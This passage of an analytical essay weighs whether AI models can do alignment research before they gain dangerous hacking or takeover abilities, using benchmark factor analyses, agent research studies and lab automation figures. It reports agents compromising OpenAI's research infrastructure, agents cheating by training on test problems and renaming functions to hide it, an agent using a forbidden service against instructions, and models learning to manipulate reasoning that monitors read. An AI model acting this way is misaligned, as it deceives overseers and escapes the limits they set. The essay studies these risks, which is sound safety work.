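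Critics also questioned which abilities will come first. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. One reader replied that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at taking control than at alignment research. Carlsmith allowed that this might be true over some range of ability, but said it wasn't the case he was most concerned with. If that range exists, AI could become dangerous before it becomes a good alignment researcher.

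Carlsmith doesn't rely on narrow skill to prevent this. He suggests that an AI could do some alignment research without long-term goals or much awareness of its own situation, but these restrictions would limit its motives and self-knowledge more than its skills. He agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects, including human psychology and computer security, than most narrow scientific work does. But leading models have already learned about these subjects from the internet, and he thinks the extra risk of using the models for alignment research is worth taking.

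## Measured skill profiles of current models

Carlsmith's critics asked whether AI will become dangerous before it becomes a good alignment researcher. Measurements can partly answer this. If the models that are best at research are always the best at hacking and deception too, developers will struggle to build a good researcher that isn't dangerous. If these abilities vary separately, it matters which develops first.

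### One number for many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on more than one, according to its *Overview*.

The formula comes from educational testing, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score is

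1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

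Since each model has only one value of *C*, the formula predicts that models will rank in the same order on every benchmark. This is nearly right, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The prediction would be much less accurate if people took the tests too. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. The index is therefore good for comparing models with each other, but not with people.

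### How much one factor explains

Other researchers have used the methods that psychologists developed for human test scores, with models in place of people. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all of twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair had exactly this correlation, one component would explain

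(1 + 11 × 0.79)/12 ≈ 81%

of the variation in scores. The actual figure was 79.4%.

Most other analyses give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%. Even for creativity scores, one factor explained 81.5% of the variation among 83 models in *AGC-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI found that one factor explained only about half of the variation, probably because its tests were more varied and it had to estimate many missing scores.

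Researchers agree less about how many smaller factors there are. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes a search for separate skills that, according to Zhu, found eight in 60 models. Other studies have found one, two or three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes these differences partly to changes in which AI systems researchers test. Zhu adds that the number also depends on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

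Models' scores on different tests usually correlate more strongly than people's. In people, the general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). If scores are normally distributed, a model three standard deviations above average on one of two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 will on average be 2.4 standard deviations above average on the other. Only about one such model in 18,000 will be below average on the second benchmark. Among people equally far above average on one of two skills that correlate at 0.4, about one in ten will be below average on the other.

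### Old models and new ones

Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Developers improve many skills at once, so a 2026 model beats a 2023 model on nearly every test, even if the skills are unrelated. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in models' scores on the general factor.

If date also accounted for half the variation on each of the two benchmarks, their correlation among models released at the same time would be

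(0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58

About one in 60 models that scored three standard deviations above average on one test would then score below average on the other. Specialists would still be unusual, but a developer who wanted one would have a more realistic chance of getting one.

Zhu's own adjustment for date lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change is wide, from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Krakauer reports that a single component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived. This might mean that abilities are becoming less correlated. But the later group contained only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would also give about 60%.

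A single index also leaves some real differences unexplained. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four tests of paid professional work and multi-step tasks, using the other eleven benchmarks in a set of twelve. The average of the eleven explained about 77% of the variation and three factors about 81%, though the average did better with some prediction methods. The typical error was nearly half a standard deviation, so a model predicted to score exactly average on a test would have roughly a one in three chance of falling outside about the middle third of models.

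After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weak second pattern. Some models did better on multi-step computer tasks, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. Most of these were Claude models, so Epoch called the pattern "Claudiness". The pattern is barely distinguishable from chance, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

None of this directly shows whether research ability and dangerous ability are correlated. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work, but they don't test hacking, deception or taking power. They also don't test original research, which takes days and has no answer key.

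### Good engineering and poor judgement

Research ability is also uneven. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission, with help from a co-author in one case.

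One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. It came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and is close to alignment research. The other question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and access to graphics processors and the open web.

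The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the harness, which the researchers fixed. But the graders gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

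The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the flaws that the human graders later considered most serious, but listed them alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to change the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and their papers were over the page limit.

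If an AI could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts to train other AIs to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer had this ability. Both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Opus 4.8 did badly when it had to decide for itself what would answer a question. It did much better in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where people had already chosen the problems and written the tests. This roughly matches the division Leike drew in 2023 between engineering and everything else.

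Some of Chen and colleagues' agents had also cheated, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The Kirgis agents began with more impressive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. They may have behaved this way because they had no automatic score to raise.

The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, they saw nearly all the same failures. Before the main experiments, nine of the eleven collaborators they asked had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

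Developers have since released more capable models, and their judgement may not lag for long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. However, reproducing results is much easier to train than judgement, because the right answer is already known.

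### What the companies measure

OpenAI's own data show a similar gap. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 standard working days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation.

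Over six months, these agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be small, and a researcher who spends 20 minutes correcting an agent on such a task still saves hours. The success rates depend on an AI classifier and cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. That alone is weak evidence that they played a small part in planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

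Anthropic has published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. An AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or had a greater role. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

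IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated each kind was.

The 26% covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't show whether Claude leads a larger or smaller share of the safety work. Anthropic does give separate figures for safety's share of computing power. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI was driving, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports.

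Those two figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose AI-driven work uses a share *q* of all the computing power for research and development. AI-driven safety work then uses 0.12*q* of the total, and all safety work uses 0.06. So the AI-driven share of safety work is

0.12*q*/0.06 = 2*q*

which is twice the share for research and development overall. This suggests that Anthropic's agents aren't avoiding safety work or waiting for other research to be automated first. It doesn't show how good their safety work is. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

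A company's measurements of itself also need outside checks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey that was too small and too coarse. The new index relies less on opinion, but it uses Claude to rate work done by Claude. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

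Conceptual alignment research is even harder to measure. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Tests like those Chen and colleagues used can show whether a fix worked, but not whether an AI can work out what a safety test has missed. The question about personas in Kirgis and colleagues' study comes closer to testing this, because the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and it failed at that step.

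### Which abilities arrived first

The proposal needs models to become useful at research before their dangerous abilities become serious. Models are good at some things and bad at others, so one could in principle be a strong researcher and a weak attacker. But a model that is better at attacking than at research is worse for the proposal than one that is equally good at both.

OpenAI's dates suggest that the unevenness does run in the opposite direction. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates the most serious ones Critical. On 7 August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached this level in cyber capabilities, and in September it said Astra was its first model to do so. It also announced the research intern in September, but it doesn't expect an automated AI researcher until March 2028, about 18 months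 later.

These dates aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI set the Critical level itself and may apply it cautiously, and it could miss or beat its March 2028 target. A model can also have serious hacking abilities without being able to cause a catastrophe by itself.

The result depends even more on how much of the research an assistant must do to count as useful. Wen and colleagues reported in April 2026 that agents had done well on a measurable alignment problem, four or five months before Astra reached the Critical level. Useful help therefore came before dangerous hacking skill if an assistant only has to find good methods for problems that people set and score, but after it if the assistant must also choose the problems.

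There are good reasons to expect this order. Hacking and research engineering both involve reading unfamiliar code, trying things and finding out why they failed. Developers can check automatically whether an attack on a test system worked, so hacking is easier to train than research judgement, which has no such check. The research skills that models gain early are therefore closely related to hacking, and research judgement, the skill alignment research most needs, comes later.

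Dangerous skills also make a model harder to use for research. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. After the August evidence about Astra, the company required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power they used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. They moved much of the work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

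### The case for a safe gap

Supporters of a narrow AI researcher can reply that this order reflects what developers have chosen to train. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on all kinds of tasks, so developers can only improve everything together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve each one.

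Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one general ability governed all of a model's skills or developers had trained each skill separately. Epoch sees Claude's relative weakness in advanced mathematics as slight evidence for separate training, because Anthropic had concentrated on other skills. It thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, since they would need less of that data if one ability governed everything. If skills are trained separately, a developer could pay to train research judgement without also training skill at hacking.

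Some dangerous skills would be easier to leave out than others. An AI that does alignment research may not need to know how to make a nerve agent, so developers could leave that out. But it does need to write code and find faults in it, so hacking is hard to leave out. Even in a contingent world, two abilities that use the same skills would tend to improve together.

Models also lag in some abilities that an AI would need to seize power by itself. Kirgis and colleagues' agents misjudged how much time they had, ignored explicit instructions and stuck with failing plans, all within six days. Taking control from people would probably require a plan that lasted much longer and could survive determined opposition. So current models may be much less dangerous by themselves than their hacking skills suggest.

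This is also the best evidence for Carlsmith's expectation that an AI able to escape human control would already be an excellent alignment researcher. If escape and alignment research both depend on good judgement over long periods, the research ability might arrive in time, but probably at about the same time as the ability to take control. That would leave little time when AI could do the research but not take control. A human attacker can also supply the judgement a model lacks, just as a human researcher can.

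Older models may offer a more reliable gap. When OpenAI restricted work with Astra, its researchers found other uses for most of the computing power. A laboratory could similarly keep using a less capable model for alignment research after a more dangerous one arrives. Claude Opus 4.6 can still search for better training methods no matter how good its successors become at hacking. People would have to choose the problems and judge the results, so the research would go more slowly than Leike hoped. The older model would also be general, so it would be safer because its abilities are weaker rather than because they are narrow.

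## Whether skill at alignment research carries over to building stronger AI

In his 2022 proposal, Leike warned that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because most of the daily work in empirical alignment research is ordinary machine learning. He didn't think this was a reason to give up the plan, because he thought AI would very likely automate machine learning research anyway once models were capable enough, in which case building an alignment MVP wouldn't change the overall pace.

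His forecast has held up well. Agents now do much of the research work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies got there by improving general models, not by building an alignment assistant. Making an alignment researcher from one of those models adds little to a trend already under way. But a separate, narrow system could speed up AI progress if it became good at machine learning research before the general models did.

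Critics of OpenAI's plan replied in 2022 and 2023 that Leike hadn't explained why automation would be fine just because it was coming anyway. The outcome depends on whether alignment research finishes before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose alignment needs ten more years at the present pace and dangerous AI is eight years away. If an assistant doubles the speed of both, alignment takes five years but dangerous AI arrives in four. If it triples the speed of alignment research and doubles the speed of progress toward dangerous AI, alignment takes three years and four months and finishes first. But Nate Soares has argued that some necessary alignment work may be hard to speed up. If two of the ten years can't be shortened, alignment takes four years and eight months even with the rest done at triple speed, which is again too late.

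One critic thought an AI assistant was unlikely to favour alignment over capabilities, because aligned AGI is probably much harder to build than unaligned AGI. Difficulty alone doesn't show this, since a tool can save more time on a hard job than on an easy one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a better reason, which is that safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to accelerate. Faster AI development is also a problem in itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that doubling the pace would halve the time researchers have to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

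Another critic doubted that companies would use their assistants mainly for alignment. He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment, and asked whether a tool that tripled everyone's output would preserve that balance. He also expected people to use the plan to justify going faster, because a researcher whose assistant doubles the speed of alignment work can argue that a slightly larger model would make it ten times as fast. Safety received 12% of the computing power used for Anthropic's AI-driven research, which partly supports him, although that was twice safety's share of research overall.

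### Two examples of intertwined progress

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. He gives one example of each influencing the other.

One is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

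1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

so a lead of two points means people should choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly. Alignment researchers wanted models to do what people intended, but the same method was, in Pachocki's words, "key to training early AI assistants". An alignment result made AI much more useful, and any developer could use it.

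His other example is chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of bad intentions. If developers reward only the outcome, training gives the model no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning. Reasoning models were a capabilities advance that produced a safety tool, which is evidence that the two kinds of research need each other, but not that alignment skill carries over to capabilities.

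Pachocki says the same progress is now making OpenAI less able to rely on this monitoring, for three reasons. Models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

A monitor could speed up capabilities research even if nobody learned from it how to build a better model. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back general AI progress. A reliable monitor would remove that obstacle, so its owner could train stronger models sooner. Whether this is good depends on whether confidence in the monitor is justified.

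He also separates goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, whether it acts on good principles even in unfamiliar situations or when nobody is watching. Customers pay for an AI that does the task, so work on goal alignment has an obvious commercial use. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long term, but its commercial use is less direct.

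### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely results on safety tests follow general capability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on twelve ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on each safety test. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

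| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in experiments on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
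| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons or attack computers | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests largely measure capability. A developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model and then present the result as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

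The choice of formula can decide which half a test belongs to. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model knows how likely it is to be right, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence, it is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time but claims 80% scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The Brier score favours the first model, although only the second one judges its own accuracy correctly. Ren and colleagues got the low correlation in the table by using just the first part of the formula.

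These results are about whether a *finding* carries over, which depends heavily on the problem. An agent that raises a model's score on a test of common misconceptions may have made the model more accurate in general, which is capabilities research. But stopping a model from flattering its users fixes a problem that tended to be worse in more capable models. Chen and colleagues also compared each model with itself before and after training, so a better starting model couldn't explain their gains. Their fixes seem to have made the models slightly worse at following instructions, which hardly suggests hidden capabilities progress.

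Findings about supervision carry over more easily. If Wen's agents had found a reliable way to train a strong model on a weak teacher's labels, developers could have used it just as well for tasks unrelated to safety.

The models in the 2024 study are old, and the correlations may have changed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, later work at the UK's AI Security Institute by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, describes safety benchmarks as redundant and heavily correlated. This could be because the benchmarks all depend on capability, or because safety training improves many kinds of behaviour together.

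The study also provides no direct evidence about skill. An agent that finds a method for reducing flattery may go on to find methods that help build stronger AI, even if the flattery method itself doesn't.

### The same experiment with a different score

Post-training turns a model that has only learned to continue text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this work on their own. It is close to a capabilities version of Chen and colleagues' experiment.

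| Step | Alignment version (Chen and colleagues) | Capabilities version (Rank and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and one known failure | An open model with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and one ability to improve |
| Literature search | Four agents write a shared survey, and each researcher agent also searches the web | The agent searches the web itself |
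| Method | The agent chooses the training method and data | The agent chooses the training method and data |
| Training run | About 30 minutes on one graphics processor, repeated for up to 48 hours | Any number of runs within 10 hours on one graphics processor |
| Score | Three to five safety tests, combined | One test of mathematics, science, coding, tool use, writing or health advice |
| Further checks | General ability, a hidden safety test and audits by another AI | A check for cheating |

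The first four steps need almost the same skills in alignment research as in capabilities research. The agent has to read papers, find data, write training code, work out why a run crashed and decide what to try next. Only the score and the checks after it differ much, and the alignment version includes part of the capabilities score. Chen and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to check that their fixes did no damage. PostTrainBench also uses GSM8K, to measure one of the seven abilities that agents try to improve.

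The models used in the two Anthropic studies can do both alignment research and the work of building stronger AI. Claude Opus 4.6, which ran Wen's experiments, had the highest score when Rank and colleagues published their results. It raised the small models' weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. Much of the gain was probably basic, since the small models score 18.1% without post-training if they are shown a few worked examples. The examples help because the models often produce the right answer in the wrong format.

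Newer models do better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8, which ran Chen's experiments, at 33.8%, about 60% of the way from the untrained models to their developers' own versions. Agents can also beat the developers on a single ability. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version, though Google was training a model to do many things at once.

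The cheating was similar too. Rank and colleagues' AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 twelve times in 84 runs, mostly for training on test problems. In one case the agent had renamed functions, apparently to disguise where the problems came from.

This evidence shows that general models have both skills, but not that learning one produces the other. No study has yet compared a range of models on both versions to see whether the same ones do well.

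Gao and colleagues come closer to testing whether the skill carries over. They built 281 post-training tasks for agents to practise on, of which about 41 (14.6%) were about safety. The tasks shared a format, so an agent could move from a safety task to a medical or mathematical one without learning a new procedure. Practice on these tasks made models much better at PostTrainBench, which has seven tests, none of them about safety. But Gao and colleagues didn't train a version on the safety tasks alone, so their results don't show how much of the skill from those tasks carries over.

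Alignment research differs from capabilities research in what researchers must do after they get a score. A company that wants an AI to be better at mathematics can stop when its mathematics score is high enough. But no single score shows whether the next AI is scheming, and the agents that Bowkis and colleagues imagine have to help people judge that. So a good alignment researcher needs nearly all the skills of a post-training engineer, plus the judgement to identify what the scores don't measure.

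Skill at alignment research should therefore carry over to capabilities research more easily than the reverse. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI might accelerate its own development without mastering open-ended research. If so, an assistant with excellent engineering skills and poor judgement, which is roughly what exists now, would help capabilities research more than alignment research.

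### Repurposing by prompt

Prompting is the cheapest way to repurpose an assistant. If the assistant is a general model, its owner only has to describe a different goal. Agents in PostTrainBench start with written instructions, a model and a way to test it, but no training code or data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 spent nine hours and 20 minutes raising a model's score on Python problems from 0% to 37.3%. Using Opus cost $4.62, and renting the graphics processor would have cost at most about $30.

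Instructions are also a weak way to keep an assistant on its assigned work. In another run, an agent was allowed to use an outside AI service only for scoring. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it wasn't allowed to use the service to make training data. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts, it used the service for that purpose anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. An instruction to do only alignment research could fail in the same way, even if nobody tried to misuse the assistant.

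A narrow system should fail when someone prompts it to do something else. But this failure would be weak evidence of narrowness, because the other methods can bring out much more capability than prompting alone.

### Repurposing with a new harness

Building a new harness takes engineering time but leaves the model unchanged. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a harness for post-training in which one agent first draws up a list of possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents then propose an experiment, run it and explain the result. They change only one part of the training at a time so they can tell what made the difference.

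With this harness, the general model GLM-5.2 scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7% in Claude Code, a standard coding harness. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 36.2% in OpenAI's own harness. Both new features seem to help. In a smaller test on one starting model, the score was 37.8% with both, 34.2% without the one-change rule, and 32.5% without the list of strategies.

An earlier model, GLM-4.7, is a better warning for anyone who wants to certify an assistant as narrow, because it looked incapable of the work when it mostly lacked the right software. In Rank and colleagues' tests it scored 7.5%, no better than leaving the small models untrained. *TrainExplorer* lists the same model at 33.4% when it used ANDES, a harness that helps an agent create training data. The two figures come from different teams and the conditions may not match exactly, but such a large gap is hard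 to explain by small differences in the set-up.

The effect isn't always so large. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Anthropic's harness and 17.3% in an open-source one. A harness can also only use the abilities a model already has, so it wouldn't enable AlphaProof to write an essay.

### Repurposing by further training

Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills as well as bring out ones it already has. Gao and colleagues recorded stronger models as they worked on the 281 tasks, then discarded sessions with bad habits, cheating or no improvement. They split the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training examples. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 13.1% on PostTrainBench before training on these examples and 30.0% afterwards. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% in the same setting. The Qwen model improved the small model it was working on in 11 of 28 cases before the training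 and in 26 afterwards.

This was cheap by the standards of AI development. Gao and colleagues limited each session to five hours, and in a sample they kept 56% of sessions. If each session used a single graphics processor, collecting the examples took at most about 2,900 processor-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues give. This estimate excludes the fees for the stronger models and the cost of the final training.

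But Qwen already had broad knowledge and could write code. The examples taught it to use those abilities for a particular job, so the experiment did not broaden a narrow system. Someone starting with a system that had never learned to read ordinary English would have far more to add, and at some point it would be easier to start from a general model.

If a model has the skills for capabilities work but declines to do it, retraining has to change only its willingness, which is easier than adding missing skills. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues and Leike's remark about an evil Claude both suggest that changing a model's willingness can take little effort.

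A laboratory that kept training its alignment assistant to get better results could also weaken the assistant's restrictions by accident. Pachocki warns that a model that learned good behaviour from well-chosen training text may lose it during intensive training for results. It can learn to distort its apparently aligned reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

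### Who holds the weights

How much these methods matter depends on who has the model's weights (its parameters). If a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can still send prompts and build a harness around the service, but the company can monitor their use and cut off their access. Outsiders can fine-tune the model only if the company allows it.

The company itself can use all three methods whenever it likes. When the weights are private, the main question is therefore whether the company will keep to its plan, which is what worried the critics of 2022 and 2023.

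With open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can do what Gao and colleagues did to Qwen, and the original developer can't monitor the result or recall the copies. Someone who steals weights can do the same, though perhaps without the code and documentation that make a model easy to run. The only obstacle left would be a real lack of skill in the model, and the effort needed to add the missing skill would show how large that obstacle was.

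### Where the transfer fails

Even after Gao and colleagues trained the Qwen model in general post-training, it remained weak at improving other models' competition mathematics and creative writing. Few of the training examples covered hard mathematics, because sessions on it had rarely succeeded. Large gains in writing often came from copying a stronger model, a method that none of the examples showed. An assistant trained only on alignment experiments might similarly lack techniques that capabilities research needs but alignment researchers seldom use, such as running a training job across thousands of processors.

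Theory is the part of alignment research furthest from building stronger AI. Proving how often a dishonest debater will lose, or how accurate a tiny network must be, doesn't teach someone how to train a larger model. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* rates how far safety papers depended on AI capabilities and finds that theory depended on them very little. The ratings don't measure how much safety research contributes to capabilities, but work that needs no capable models also gives an AI assistant little practice at training them. A developer who turned a theorem about debate into a training method might still get a more capable model from it.

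Leike suggested that AI would help alignment most, relative to capabilities research, if it helped clarify alignment's basic concepts, because machine learning needs less help of that kind. One of his critics agreed that a system might be better at this conceptual work than at capabilities research if the two really do require different kinds of thinking. But conceptual work requires something close to the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, so AI is currently worst at the alignment work that carries over least to building stronger AI.

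## Attempts to make a model better at alignment work than at other work

A developer who starts with a general model could still try to make it better at alignment research than at building stronger AI. They could train it on alignment tasks, train it to decline capabilities research, leave some knowledge out of it, or restrict its tools and users.

### Training on alignment tasks

The most direct method is to reward a model for solving alignment problems. Gao and colleagues came closest to this, but only about one in seven of their practice tasks concerned safety, and the practice made models better at capabilities work. To give a model an advantage in alignment alone, a developer would have to reward something that capabilities research doesn't need, and it is hard to say where that reward would come from.

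Test scores are the easiest source of reward for training an agent in alignment research. A program could run Chen and colleagues' tests and reward the agent whenever it makes a small model more honest. But the agent would earn its rewards by finding data, fixing training code and reading logs, so it would mostly improve at those skills. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested having a language model search years of online alignment discussion for ideas that people could turn into scored tasks. This would give agents more practice, but only in the part of alignment research they already do best.

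People could instead reward research that they judge to be good. This would cover choosing problems and interpreting results, but it would also reward work that only looks good. Suppose judges give each idea a score equal to its true quality plus its superficial appeal. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviations *σ*_q and *σ*_a, an idea that scores *S* points above average will on average be better in quality by

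*S* × *σ*_q² / (*σ*_q² + *σ*_a²)

When quality and appeal vary equally, an idea that scores 3 points above average is really 1.5 points better, but when appeal varies three times as much, it is only 0.3 points better. The second case is probably closer to conceptual research, where judges can't use experiments to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith hoped to check an AI's behaviour on moderately difficult problems before trusting it on harder ones. Another reader objected that an AI which had learned what looks good to humans would pass those checks even if it wasn't scheming.

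Training an AI by imitation doesn't require scoring its work. Carlsmith considers training an AI to copy a top alignment researcher so closely that people could trust it even where they can't check its work. He leaves open whether this is possible, and no single researcher has written very much to copy. Success wouldn't make the AI narrow either, because a good copy of an alignment researcher could switch to other work as easily as the researcher could.

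### Declining capabilities research

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, by rewarding refusals on examples. They could do the same with requests to make AI more capable. In the closest experiment, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), small language models were trained to refuse medical questions. The refusals generalised better in models trained on text with the medical parts removed than in models trained on all of it. A model therefore doesn't have to be good at a subject to recognise it and refuse.

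Medicine, however, is fairly easy to distinguish from other subjects. A question about a drug's dose looks medical whoever asks it. Alignment and capabilities researchers use the same words, code and data, so an assistant often can't tell from a request which kind of research it would be helping.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to raise a reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 70% to 80%. An alignment researcher might want this because the reward model scores flattering answers too highly, and any chatbot trained on its scores learns to flatter. A product team might want it because a chatbot trained on better scores will be more useful and sell better. Both would send the same files and measure success the same way.

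The assistant could look at the examples that the reward model gets wrong. The request looks like alignment work if most of them involve flattery, and like capabilities work if most involve computer code. But some of the code examples may be programs that cheat on their tests, and a chatbot trained with a reward model that misses those will learn to cheat. The assistant could also ask what the user plans to do, but it would have to trust the answer, and the user can train anything with the improved reward model. A user who expects a refusal can also split the job into requests that nobody would refuse, such as removing duplicate examples or finding out why a training run crashed.

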